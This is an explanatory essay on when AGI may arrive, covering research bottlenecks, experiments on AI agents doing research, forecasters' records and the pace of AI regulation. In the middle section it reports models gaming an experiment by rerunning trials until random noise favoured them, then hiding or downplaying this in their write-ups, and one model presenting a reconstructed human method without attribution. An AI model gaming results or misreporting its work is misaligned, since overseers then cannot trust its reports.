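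People also learn on the job. After six months, an employee knows which colleague to ask, which data not to trust and how quickly the boss expects things done. A language model normally has the same parameters at the end of a project as at the start, and can carry over only what it or its software has written down. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, told Patel that if there is no superintelligence in 2036, part of his default explanation would be that continual learning wasn't solved.

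Models have made some progress in learning from experience, however. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* describes a test in which models play the same board game ten times. Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially with practice, and they improved nearly as much as people did. Ten rounds of a board game are very different from six months in an office, where feedback is slow and there is no score. But forecasts that rest on models being unable to learn from experience should probably be earlier.

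The other reply is that AI can go quite suddenly from being no use on a task to finishing it. A person still has to find and fix the mistakes in a report that meets 65% of the requirements, but not in one that meets them all. Epoch now partly automates making basic charts, and has dropped them from its test because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable one on the first try. Hong and colleagues expect other tasks to follow. They also warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the work alone, since the models may have met the easy requirements first.

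Physical work is a separate obstacle, and it affects Erdil's date much more than most other forecasts. If robots still can't wire a house in 2035, full automation won't have arrived, but AGI, in the sense of AI that can do nearly all cognitive work, could have existed for several years.

### The steps that AI does not speed up

AI research needs labor, computing power, time for experiments to run, and good choices about what to study. If AI supplies unlimited labor but nothing else, the other three limit the pace of research.

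Suppose a research project takes ten weeks. The researchers spend eight of them writing code, analyzing results and drafting the paper, and the other two waiting for a model to train. If AI makes the researchers' part a hundred times faster, those eight weeks shrink to about half a day, but the training run still takes two weeks. The whole project then takes about 2.1 weeks, which is only 4.8 times as fast. Even if AI did the researchers' part instantly, the project would be only five times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

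Cotra's calculation has no such ceiling, because extra labor always speeds up discovery in it, though by less and less. Whether the ceiling exists depends on whether researchers can substitute thought for experiments. If a better researcher could learn as much from a one-week training run, the project in the example would take 1.1 weeks, and AI would have made it about nine times as fast.

AI can also shorten the training runs themselves by making the code more efficient. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model (training it further for a particular purpose). METR randomly assigned them Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This was a single task with an obvious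 measure of success, but companies run such scripts constantly, and every improvement frees computing power for more experiments.

So the bottlenecks can move, and nobody knows how far. Epoch AI has tried to map them by dividing a leading AI company's research into more than sixty tasks and rating how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. But a count of automated tasks could mislead. If AI did 59 of 60 tasks but the last one now takes half the time, research would go at most twice as fast.

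METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic, which counts against this line of argument. But bottlenecks are often hard to see until research reaches them. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) give the example of energy for data centers, whose importance people did not realize until companies began investing hundreds of billions of dollars. They think the next bottleneck might be data that can come only from real-world experiments, or agents' weakness at open-ended research.

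### How well AI does open-ended research

Kirgis and colleagues measured that weakness using two unpublished AI papers. The researchers who wrote each paper stated its main question, and AI agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer it. The same researchers judged the results. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers in training or looked them up online.

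The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, for reasons visible in the logs. The agents proposed some directions that the reviewers found impressive, then quickly dropped them based on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course after that. When their own automated reviews raised serious problems, they added caveats to their findings instead of running better experiments. They also stopped with hours left and less than half of the model budget spent, even though the researchers had encouraged them to use it all.

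The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have favored the approach they themselves had taken. Two papers are also a very small sample. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who led the project, are well known for doubting that AI progress will be explosive, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the study. They recruited some collaborators who disagreed with them.

The software that runs an agent can also make a model look worse than it is. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) gives an example from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models work out unfamiliar games. The official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. When testers kept the reasoning and summarized old moves instead of deleting them, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Better software might similarly fix agents' tendency to stop early, but it seems less likely to fix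 their tendency to abandon good ideas because of bad data.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a larger experiment on a single invention. Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each, with no internet access, and asked them to invent a training method. It compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method.

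GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5 achieved 2%, which amounts to no improvement. A generous reading would give Sol 35%, but its method made training much slower, and Sol seems to have copied it from earlier work. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until random variation made their methods look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol did not mention its own reruns in its write-up.

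Epoch also tried two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which probably had the paper in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly reconstructing the human method without saying so, but still didn't match it. Fable 5.1 started to implement the method and gave up after several bad results. This suggests that finding the idea is only part of the difficulty, since models that already know the method have trouble making it work.

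The comparison is harsh in one respect, because Epoch picked a human method that had worked. Most human researchers with 3,000 GPU-hours would probably not have invented anything as good. The experiment therefore shows that AI can't yet match a successful paper on demand, which is harder than matching a typical researcher. Owen and Bye also say that progress has been exceptionally fast and the scores would have been far lower a year earlier.

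Choosing what to study requires research taste. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. The researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

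Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. With only 92 pairs, most models' scores could not be distinguished from the 50% expected from guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models on general tests of agents, so being good at other work does not guarantee good judgment about research.

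Researchers also found the task hard. Their estimated agreement was only 53% before the discussions and before Baig and colleagues selected the clearest cases. The 77% therefore applies to proposals on which experts could agree after discussion, and researchers' everyday judgment may be much less reliable. Fable 5 also reached 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different questions.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from much more data. The study gave AI agents the literature of a research area up to 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with the papers that human researchers in the area published in 2026. The agents were fairly good at finding the directions that people went on to pursue, but much worse at turning them into concrete approaches. In blind reviews, experts gave the lowest marks to the proposals whose ideas no human paper shared,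 which suggests that the agents weren't losing points for having original ideas that were better than the human ones.

The best evidence on the other side comes from *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well models design experiments for a given problem. For the human baseline, *TasteVal* paid 24 researchers with relevant experience, from organizations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before they started. At least two researchers attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted. The researchers and the models had the same computing budget, and the same AI wrote their code. Claude Opus 5.5 still beat the human baseline. *TasteVal* finds that its skill was equivalent to having 2.3 times as much computing power, and that this multiplier doubles about every three months.

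If that trend continues, the limit in the ten-week example would not hold for long, because an AI that designs better experiments needs fewer of them. *TasteVal* is hard to reconcile with *IdeaTaste*, which found models weakest at this step of making an idea concrete. The two may differ because *TasteVal* gives the model a well-defined problem and lets it learn from results, whereas a proposal has to be good before anyone runs an experiment. Or Opus 5.5 may be better than the models *IdeaTaste* tested.

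Models' success in mathematics makes their failures at research more puzzling, because it shows that they do not lack original ideas, at least in that field. They have solved Millennium Prize problems. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November, Mowshowitz (2026) noted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The proof was made with Claude and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

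A better explanation is that ideas in mathematics are much easier to check. A proof in Lean either passes or fails, checking it takes little compute, and chance doesn't affect the result. Testing a new training method can take hundreds of GPU-hours, and random variation can make a useless one look good. Epoch's experiment had a clear measure of success, yet both models ended up exploiting the noise in it, which weakens Patel's argument that AI research resembles mathematics because it has such measures. Anthropic tested automated safety research on problems such as deception because public benchmarks can show whether a fix works. On those problems, the agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

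The timeline therefore depends partly on how much open-ended research AGI requires. Kapoor and Narayanan think that AI will keep speeding up narrow, measurable work such as making models more efficient, but that this won't lead to explosive progress. If they are wrong and a long series of measurable improvements is enough, AI research could reach AGI quickly even if AI is bad at choosing research questions.

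### From invention to use

Narayanan and Kapoor have another reason to expect slow change, which would apply even if AI research sped up. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between inventing new methods, developing applications that use them, and adoption, when people and organizations change how they work. Each stage has its own pace. Factories had electric motors for decades before productivity rose much, because owners first had to redesign buildings and production lines laid out around steam engines. A hospital can't adopt an AI doctor as fast as a company can release one, because the hospital has to test the system, decide who is responsible for its mistakes and retrain staff.

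AI's economic effect so far fits this picture. The leading AI companies' revenue is still less than 0.1% of world output. Revenue understates AI's value to its users, but it is hard to see how AI could have replaced a large share of the world's workers with revenue this small, unless it did their work for almost nothing. Todd's argument instead relies on how fast that revenue is growing.

Hong and colleagues offer an explanation other than slow adoption. They suggest that AI has had little economic impact because its work isn't yet good enough to use without a person checking it. If they are right, the effect could grow quickly once models pass that threshold, even if hospitals and law firms stay just as cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation implies that the delay will persist however good the models get. Both explanations may be partly true, and the small effect so far is consistent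 with either.

Slow adoption has a more basic problem as an argument about when AGI will arrive, because LEAP's definition requires the system to be on sale but doesn't require anyone to buy it. AGI could arrive in 2030 and take until 2050 to change most workplaces. AI companies can also use their own models the day they finish them, so recursive self-improvement doesn't have to wait for anyone else to adopt them. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect mass unemployment to come later than AGI, but a much weaker reason to expect AGI itself to be late.

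### What current methods may lack

Some researchers think companies are improving the wrong kind of system. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that large language models are a dead end on the way to superintelligence. He left Meta to build machines that learn how the physical world works, for example from video.

One of LeCun's best-known predictions has failed. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2022, he said that no amount of training on text alone would teach a model that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains this. GPT-4 could answer such questions a little over a year later. His broader claim could still be true, because describing how an object moves is much easier than controlling a robot that has to catch it.

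François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, made a more measurable claim. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and he designed puzzles that are easy for people but can't be solved from memory. In 2024 he argued that larger language models would not solve them. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved most of the first set. Chollet accepted this as a real breakthrough, and he could fairly say that earlier language models had not done the same thing. But o3 was still a language model trained with reinforcement learning, so OpenAI had not needed a new kind of system to build it.

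The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and was nearly solved within about six months. On September 3, Willison (2026) noted that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%. In November GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%, and on the 25 public games it used 64.1% fewer moves than the human baseline, according to 凤凰网. By the test's measure, current methods can produce a system that works out new games more efficiently than people do. Joscha Bach's objection still applies, because the model needed a vast amount of text before it played its first game.

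Patel asked Millidge for the most likely technical reason that superintelligence might not exist by 2036. Millidge said that AI could become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or a training environment, but a gap could still persist between those and the real world. He thought this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already produces skills that carry over to tasks outside the training. A possible example of such a gap came two months later, when Browne called GPT-6.2 Astra the worst model release in OpenAI's history on the day it came out, though he also praised its novel solutions and its skill at using a computer.

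## What forecasters expect and how well they have done

Forecasters who know all these arguments still disagree by decades. One reason is that they are forecasting different things, from an AI that can replace a company's programmers to one that can replace almost everybody.

Two of the forecasts in the table are old. Dario Amodei's entry comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), which said that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. The figure for Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, comes from an undated page on Longterm Wiki and probably dates from early 2025. Amodei and the Metaculus community both moved to later dates during 2025, according to FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), so neither entry reliably shows what they expect today.

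| Forecaster | Date made | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050, middle half 2039–2065 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030) |
| Brendan Halstead | August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2029 (January 2027 to January 2050) |
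| Eli Lifland | August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) |
| AI Futures authors | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures authors | November 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Ege Erdil | 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Demis Hassabis | Undated | AI with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain | 2030, give or take a year |
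| Dario Amodei | By April 2025 | AGI | Within five years |
| Metaculus | Undated, probably early 2025 | AGI | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2031 |

The ranges for the automated coder run from the 10th to the 90th percentile and show uncertainty that the medians leave out. Lifland gives even odds of an automated coder by January 2030, but also a 10% chance that it will arrive after October 2070.

The AI Futures forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so a law that delayed development by five years would not prove them wrong. LEAP's question has no such condition, so its panelists' dates should already allow for whatever regulation they expect.

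### What LEAP's experts actually predicted

LEAP's median of 2050 applies only if more than half of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. Forecasting Research asked panelists how likely this was, then asked in what year it would happen if it did. The years in the table come only from the second question, so they leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century.

Multiplying the two answers gives the overall chance:

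- by 2039, 80% × 25% = 20%
- by 2050, 80% × 50% = 40%
- by 2065, 80% × 75% = 60%

The overall chance therefore reaches 50% in the late 2050s rather than 2050. These products are approximate, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. The chance by 2030 must be well under 20%, but LEAP's experts are far from ruling out AGI in the next thirteen years.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, asks people to predict a panel's verdict on whether AGI exists, rather than whether it will exist, so that it can score the forecasts later. People already disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI, and they may still disagree about its successors in 2050, but a vote has a definite result. However, each answer combines a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that AGI will exist before 2100, and thinks the panel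 would have a 90% chance of recognizing it and would never declare it by mistake. That expert should answer 81%. Another expert who trusts the panel completely but is only 81% sure that AGI will exist by then should give the same answer.

In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal used an earlier LEAP question to show how much a forecaster's estimate of the chance of rapid AI progress can differ from their estimate of the chance that a panel will call it rapid. The institute had reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. Someone who believes that, and who expects the panel to call progress rapid 90% of the time if it is and 20% of the time if it isn't, should put the chance of a "rapid" verdict at 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

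The question was even further from the reported result because it asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030, which is a share of people and not a probability. In titotal's example, the best answer would be about 35% under one scoring rule and about 20% under another. Few people would work this out during a long survey, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted he had answered the wrong question. The institute corrected its report but maintained that the mistake had little effect on the main findings. titotal accepted that some questions need to be scorable, but wanted LEAP to also ask panelists directly what they believe.

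Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objected in a comment under titotal's post that even the "slow" scenario had household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers by the end of 2030, while Metaculus users did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. Panelists who expected less progress still had to choose "slow" as the closest match, and the scenarios may have led others to think that a lot of progress was the minimum.

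The AGI question avoids the worst of these problems because forecasters answer it with a probability. But its definition covers every non-physical occupation, which may lead them to give later dates. In an earlier survey, AI researchers gave much later dates for automating every occupation than for automating every task, even though occupations are made up of tasks.

LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizon are another reason for caution. The median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and gave even odds that it would reach eight hours by 2030. Getting from 3.4 hours to eight takes about one and a quarter doublings, which would take until around September 2027 even at the old pace of one every seven months. Either the experts expected progress to slow to less than one doubling every two years, or they didn't check one answer against the other. Superforecasters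 were more consistent, with a median of 2028 for eight hours.

The longest 80% horizon was an hour and a half when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That increase was most of the growth panelists had expected for the rest of the year.

### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts often and in public. When it published *AI 2027*, its forecasters thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI. Their medians were somewhat later because their forecasts included a long tail of later dates.

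AGI forecasts then moved later during 2025. FutureSearch compared researchers who had published at least two precise forecasts and found that the forecaster Peter Wildeford, Amodei and the Metaculus community had also moved their dates later. Only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier that year.

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) helps explain why people came to expect AGI later even though AI was improving faster than before. METR's 50% time horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, well ahead of its historical pace. But there had been reasonable arguments for much faster progress, which might have taken the horizon to eight hours by August. Companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning and made several very large training runs without producing such a jump. Anyone whose early date depended on one had good reason to move it back.

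In early 2026 the forecasts reversed direction and moved earlier. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that METR had revised its measurements, new models had stayed on the faster trend, and both men had shortened their estimates of the doubling time. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone would bring his date forward by about six months, so roughly a third of his total shift came from his impression of one model rather than from the trend.

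By August his median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. METR's assessment of Anthropic then led to a much larger change. In November Lifland and colleagues all said that a superhuman AI researcher, normally a later milestone than the automated coder, would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland's forecast had moved more than two years earlier in three months.

LEAP's panel has moved in the same direction, but far less. Forecasting Research asked panelists in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where a technology of the century, such as electricity, scores 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. Both rounds took place before METR's report on Anthropic, so the answers don't reflect it.

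Every forecaster in FutureSearch's comparison who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because they were reacting to the same few models and measurements, and to one another. Lifland and colleagues say, for example, that Kokotajlo chose his doubling time for coding uplift partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. Forecasts that keep moving the same way are also somewhat suspicious, because forecasters who can tell which direction their next revision will take should make it now.

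Zvi Mowshowitz thinks many of the November revisions came late for this reason. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he asks why people needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own progress for months. He agrees with the direction of the revisions but puts the odds of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a bit less than even. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

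Karthik Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings, then had second thoughts. Tadepalli (2026) writes in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's evidence is about how fast AI is automating AI research, whereas many people with long timelines doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that is good at everything. If someone expects a shortage of data from other fields to hold AI back, nothing METR found at Anthropic should change that expectation.

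He also doubts that AI explains most of the speed-up. METR did not rule out that faster growth in the computing power available for experiments was an important cause. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to let them run more experiments. One of Greenblatt's models implies that if that computing power grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast, with no change in how much AI helped.

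Tadepalli then calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, as larger estimates suggest, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its frontier models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, which he calculates implies a speed-up of only about 1.3-fold. The comparison leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 was already giving, and OpenAI may have automated less than Anthropic. But the tenfold speed-up that Cotra derived from METR's report is far larger, and people probably think harder about what they would sacrifice than about a multiplier in an informal poll.

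### Todd's audit

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own, with what had happened. He concluded that almost everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Superforecasters and the public did worst, and AI experts did somewhat better. The main exception was company leaders, who were only a little too optimistic. Advances they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

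| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours at the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
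| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Forecasters were furthest off on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, was one of the few people to predict it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy."

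Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He wasn't sure that the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly scores rise in the middle of a benchmark's range. On a steady exponential trend, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. He did better on the 80% time horizon. His forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 still looked about right in October, but his revenue forecast of $225 billion may be too high.

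*AI 2027* did well for such an aggressive scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this to about 75% in July, and by August the AI Futures authors' estimate was 70–90%. If that pace held, an event that the scenario sets at the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than in the scenario, but the best score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with 85% in the scenario.

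The authors graded their own work, and some of the grades depend on estimates they later changed. AI's contribution to research was behind schedule in February mainly because they had lowered their estimate of where it started. Nine months later, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that this contribution was five months ahead of the scenario. Revenue and benchmark scores are much better evidence of how well *AI 2027* has done.

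### Whether the errors carry over to AGI

"Almost everyone" is too strong even for benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a separate survey of forecasts for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Respondents' forecasts were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, but 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, as Lifland and Kokotajlo note.

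Even so, forecasters more often underestimate benchmark scores than overestimate them. The clearest case is LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert predicted that the best model would solve 33% of the hard ones by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so shortly after the survey closed. A reader commented that the set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five and earlier models had solved three between them. The forecast was still wrong by years, but GPT-5.2 reached 33% by solving only two more problems than the earlier models combined.

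An older Open Philanthropy analysis of a Metaculus tournament found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. AI researchers have done better than the 2054 figure suggests. In 2016, 352 of them gave dates for 32 milestones. After ChatGPT launched, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their forecasts "just right" overall, though AI still couldn't fold laundry or play Angry Birds well.

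Well-known people's predictions have mostly erred in the other direction. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five of them and counted four as misses, all too optimistic. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by then. The sample is tiny, and it is biased because the ledger tracks the most prominent predictions. The results also conflict with Todd's finding less than they seem to, because the ledger counts a prediction as a miss even if the event happens a year late.

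The more serious difficulty is inferring the date of AGI from benchmarks. A benchmark shows when AI becomes good at one thing, often something developers have worked hard on. LEAP's definition of AGI requires AI to be good at every non-physical occupation, so the date depends on whichever one AI learns last. OpenAI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem came 28 years ahead of the researchers' median, but if AI takes until 2045 to learn to run a hospital department, LEAP's experts will have been about right. The experts' record on benchmarks is a reason to move their AGI date somewhat earlier, but it doesn't show by how much.

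The track record matters more for forecasts of the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher, because progress toward them depends more on programming and other work that is easy to measure. But even this work is becoming hard to measure. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, and by March she thought this was much too low. METR can't reliably measure time horizons that long, so it may be impossible to say how wrong she was.

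Forecasters have been most accurate about the economy. Todd and most others expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. In his 2025 article, he predicted that most of the economy would "continue pretty much as normal for a while," while arguing that AGI might arrive by 2030. If the economy stays normal as AI advances, an AI company could automate its own research before lawmakers who are waiting for mass unemployment or a jump in growth have acted.

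## How long it takes to regulate AI

An AI rule can take anywhere from about a day to more than seven years to become binding after a government starts work on it. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department froze Anthropic's most powerful models with a single letter. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the last of its main duties will not apply until August 2028. For someone who expects AGI by 2030, the questions are therefore which kinds of rule can be ready by then and what lawmakers have to give up to have them ready.

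### Why law tends to lag

The pacing problem is the old observation that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. Legislators have to agree on a text, officials have to write the details, and companies need time to comply. Faster technology doesn't speed up any of these steps. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* describes AI as a severe case, in which rules take years and the technology changes in months. If METR's task time horizon keeps doubling every four months, the best models will be able to do tasks eight times as long after one year and 512 times as long after three. A law that defines dangerous models by a test score could therefore be out of date before it applies, though a duty to report serious accidents would not be.

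David Collingridge described a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), one that faster lawmaking would not solve. When a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission early in the twentieth century thought the worst thing about cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Regulators could do something about dust, but nobody could have foreseen how cars would reshape cities. Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct later. For lawmakers, being able to amend a rule quickly may therefore matter as much as being able to pass it quickly.

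### The EU AI Act

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by risk. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and put strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. EU governments agreed on their position in December 2022, and the European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023. Negotiators settled on a common text in December 2023. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, three years and three months after the proposal.

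The Act bound almost nobody when it entered into force, because it applies in stages. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists February 2, 2025, as the start date for the bans and August 2, 2025, for the duties on companies that make general-purpose models, the kind that could lead to AGI. The bans took effect three years and nine months after the Act was proposed, and the duties took effect after four years and three months.

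The figure for general-purpose models overstates how long those rules took, because the 2021 proposal had no duties for such models. EU governments outlined some in 2022, and Parliament wrote much more detailed ones in June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT launched. It took a little over two years from Parliament's text for the duties to apply, and another year before the Commission could fine a company for breaking them.

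The Act's slow passage also had an advantage. If the EU had finished in eighteen months, it would have passed the law in October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT's release, with almost nothing in it about the models that soon mattered most. The drafters faced Collingridge's dilemma, in that they were early enough to shape the technology but didn't yet know which part of it to regulate.

The high-risk duties have taken longest. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment moved their start from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems such as hiring software. For AI built into products already covered by their own safety rules, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The duties for these products will have taken seven years and three months. A few older government systems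 have until the end of 2030, the year Hassabis expects AGI.

The delay was mostly for technical reasons. The high-risk duties require a system to be accurate and robust, for example, but somebody has to decide how accurate it must be and how to test it. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the postponement was meant to give policymakers more time to write the standards, tools and guidelines that companies would need. A company doesn't need a technical standard to stop social scoring, so the bans could start early. For general-purpose models, experts convened by the Commission took less than a year to write a voluntary code of practice, which companies could use to show they were complying.

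The amendment passed quickly. The Commission proposed it on November 19, 2025, and Parliament adopted its position on June 16, 2026, according to the Council of the EU (2026). It took effect on July 27, a little over eight months after the proposal and six days before the original high-risk duties would have begun. This suggests the Centre for Future Generations was wrong to expect that the Act would be difficult to amend.

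Still, this was an unusually easy case, because most of the amendment gave companies more time and lawmakers had a fixed deadline to agree. The amendment also banned some further uses of AI, as Orrick notes, so the EU can add a prohibition quickly when there is wide support for it. It is less clear that the EU could impose a costly new duty on AI companies in eight months.

### California and New York

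California needed two attempts to regulate the most capable models. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the first bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down, pay for outside audits, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as helping someone cause mass casualties. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He objected that a law based on a model's size and cost could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous.

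Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and expanded it that summer, after the group recommended more transparency. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Under SB 53, the largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

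SB 53 took effect just under twelve months after it was introduced. But Wiener had already learned from the argument over SB 1047 what Newsom would not sign, so it seems fairer to count from February 2024, when SB 1047 was introduced, which gives almost 23 months. Much of SB 53's speed came from dropping SB 1047's audits, shutdown requirement and ban on releasing dangerous models. SB 53 also limits fines to $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for companies with tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

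New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. Lawmakers introduced it in March 2025 and passed it in June. That version banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after she and lawmakers agreed to drop the ban and bring the text much closer to California's law. Companies will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's.

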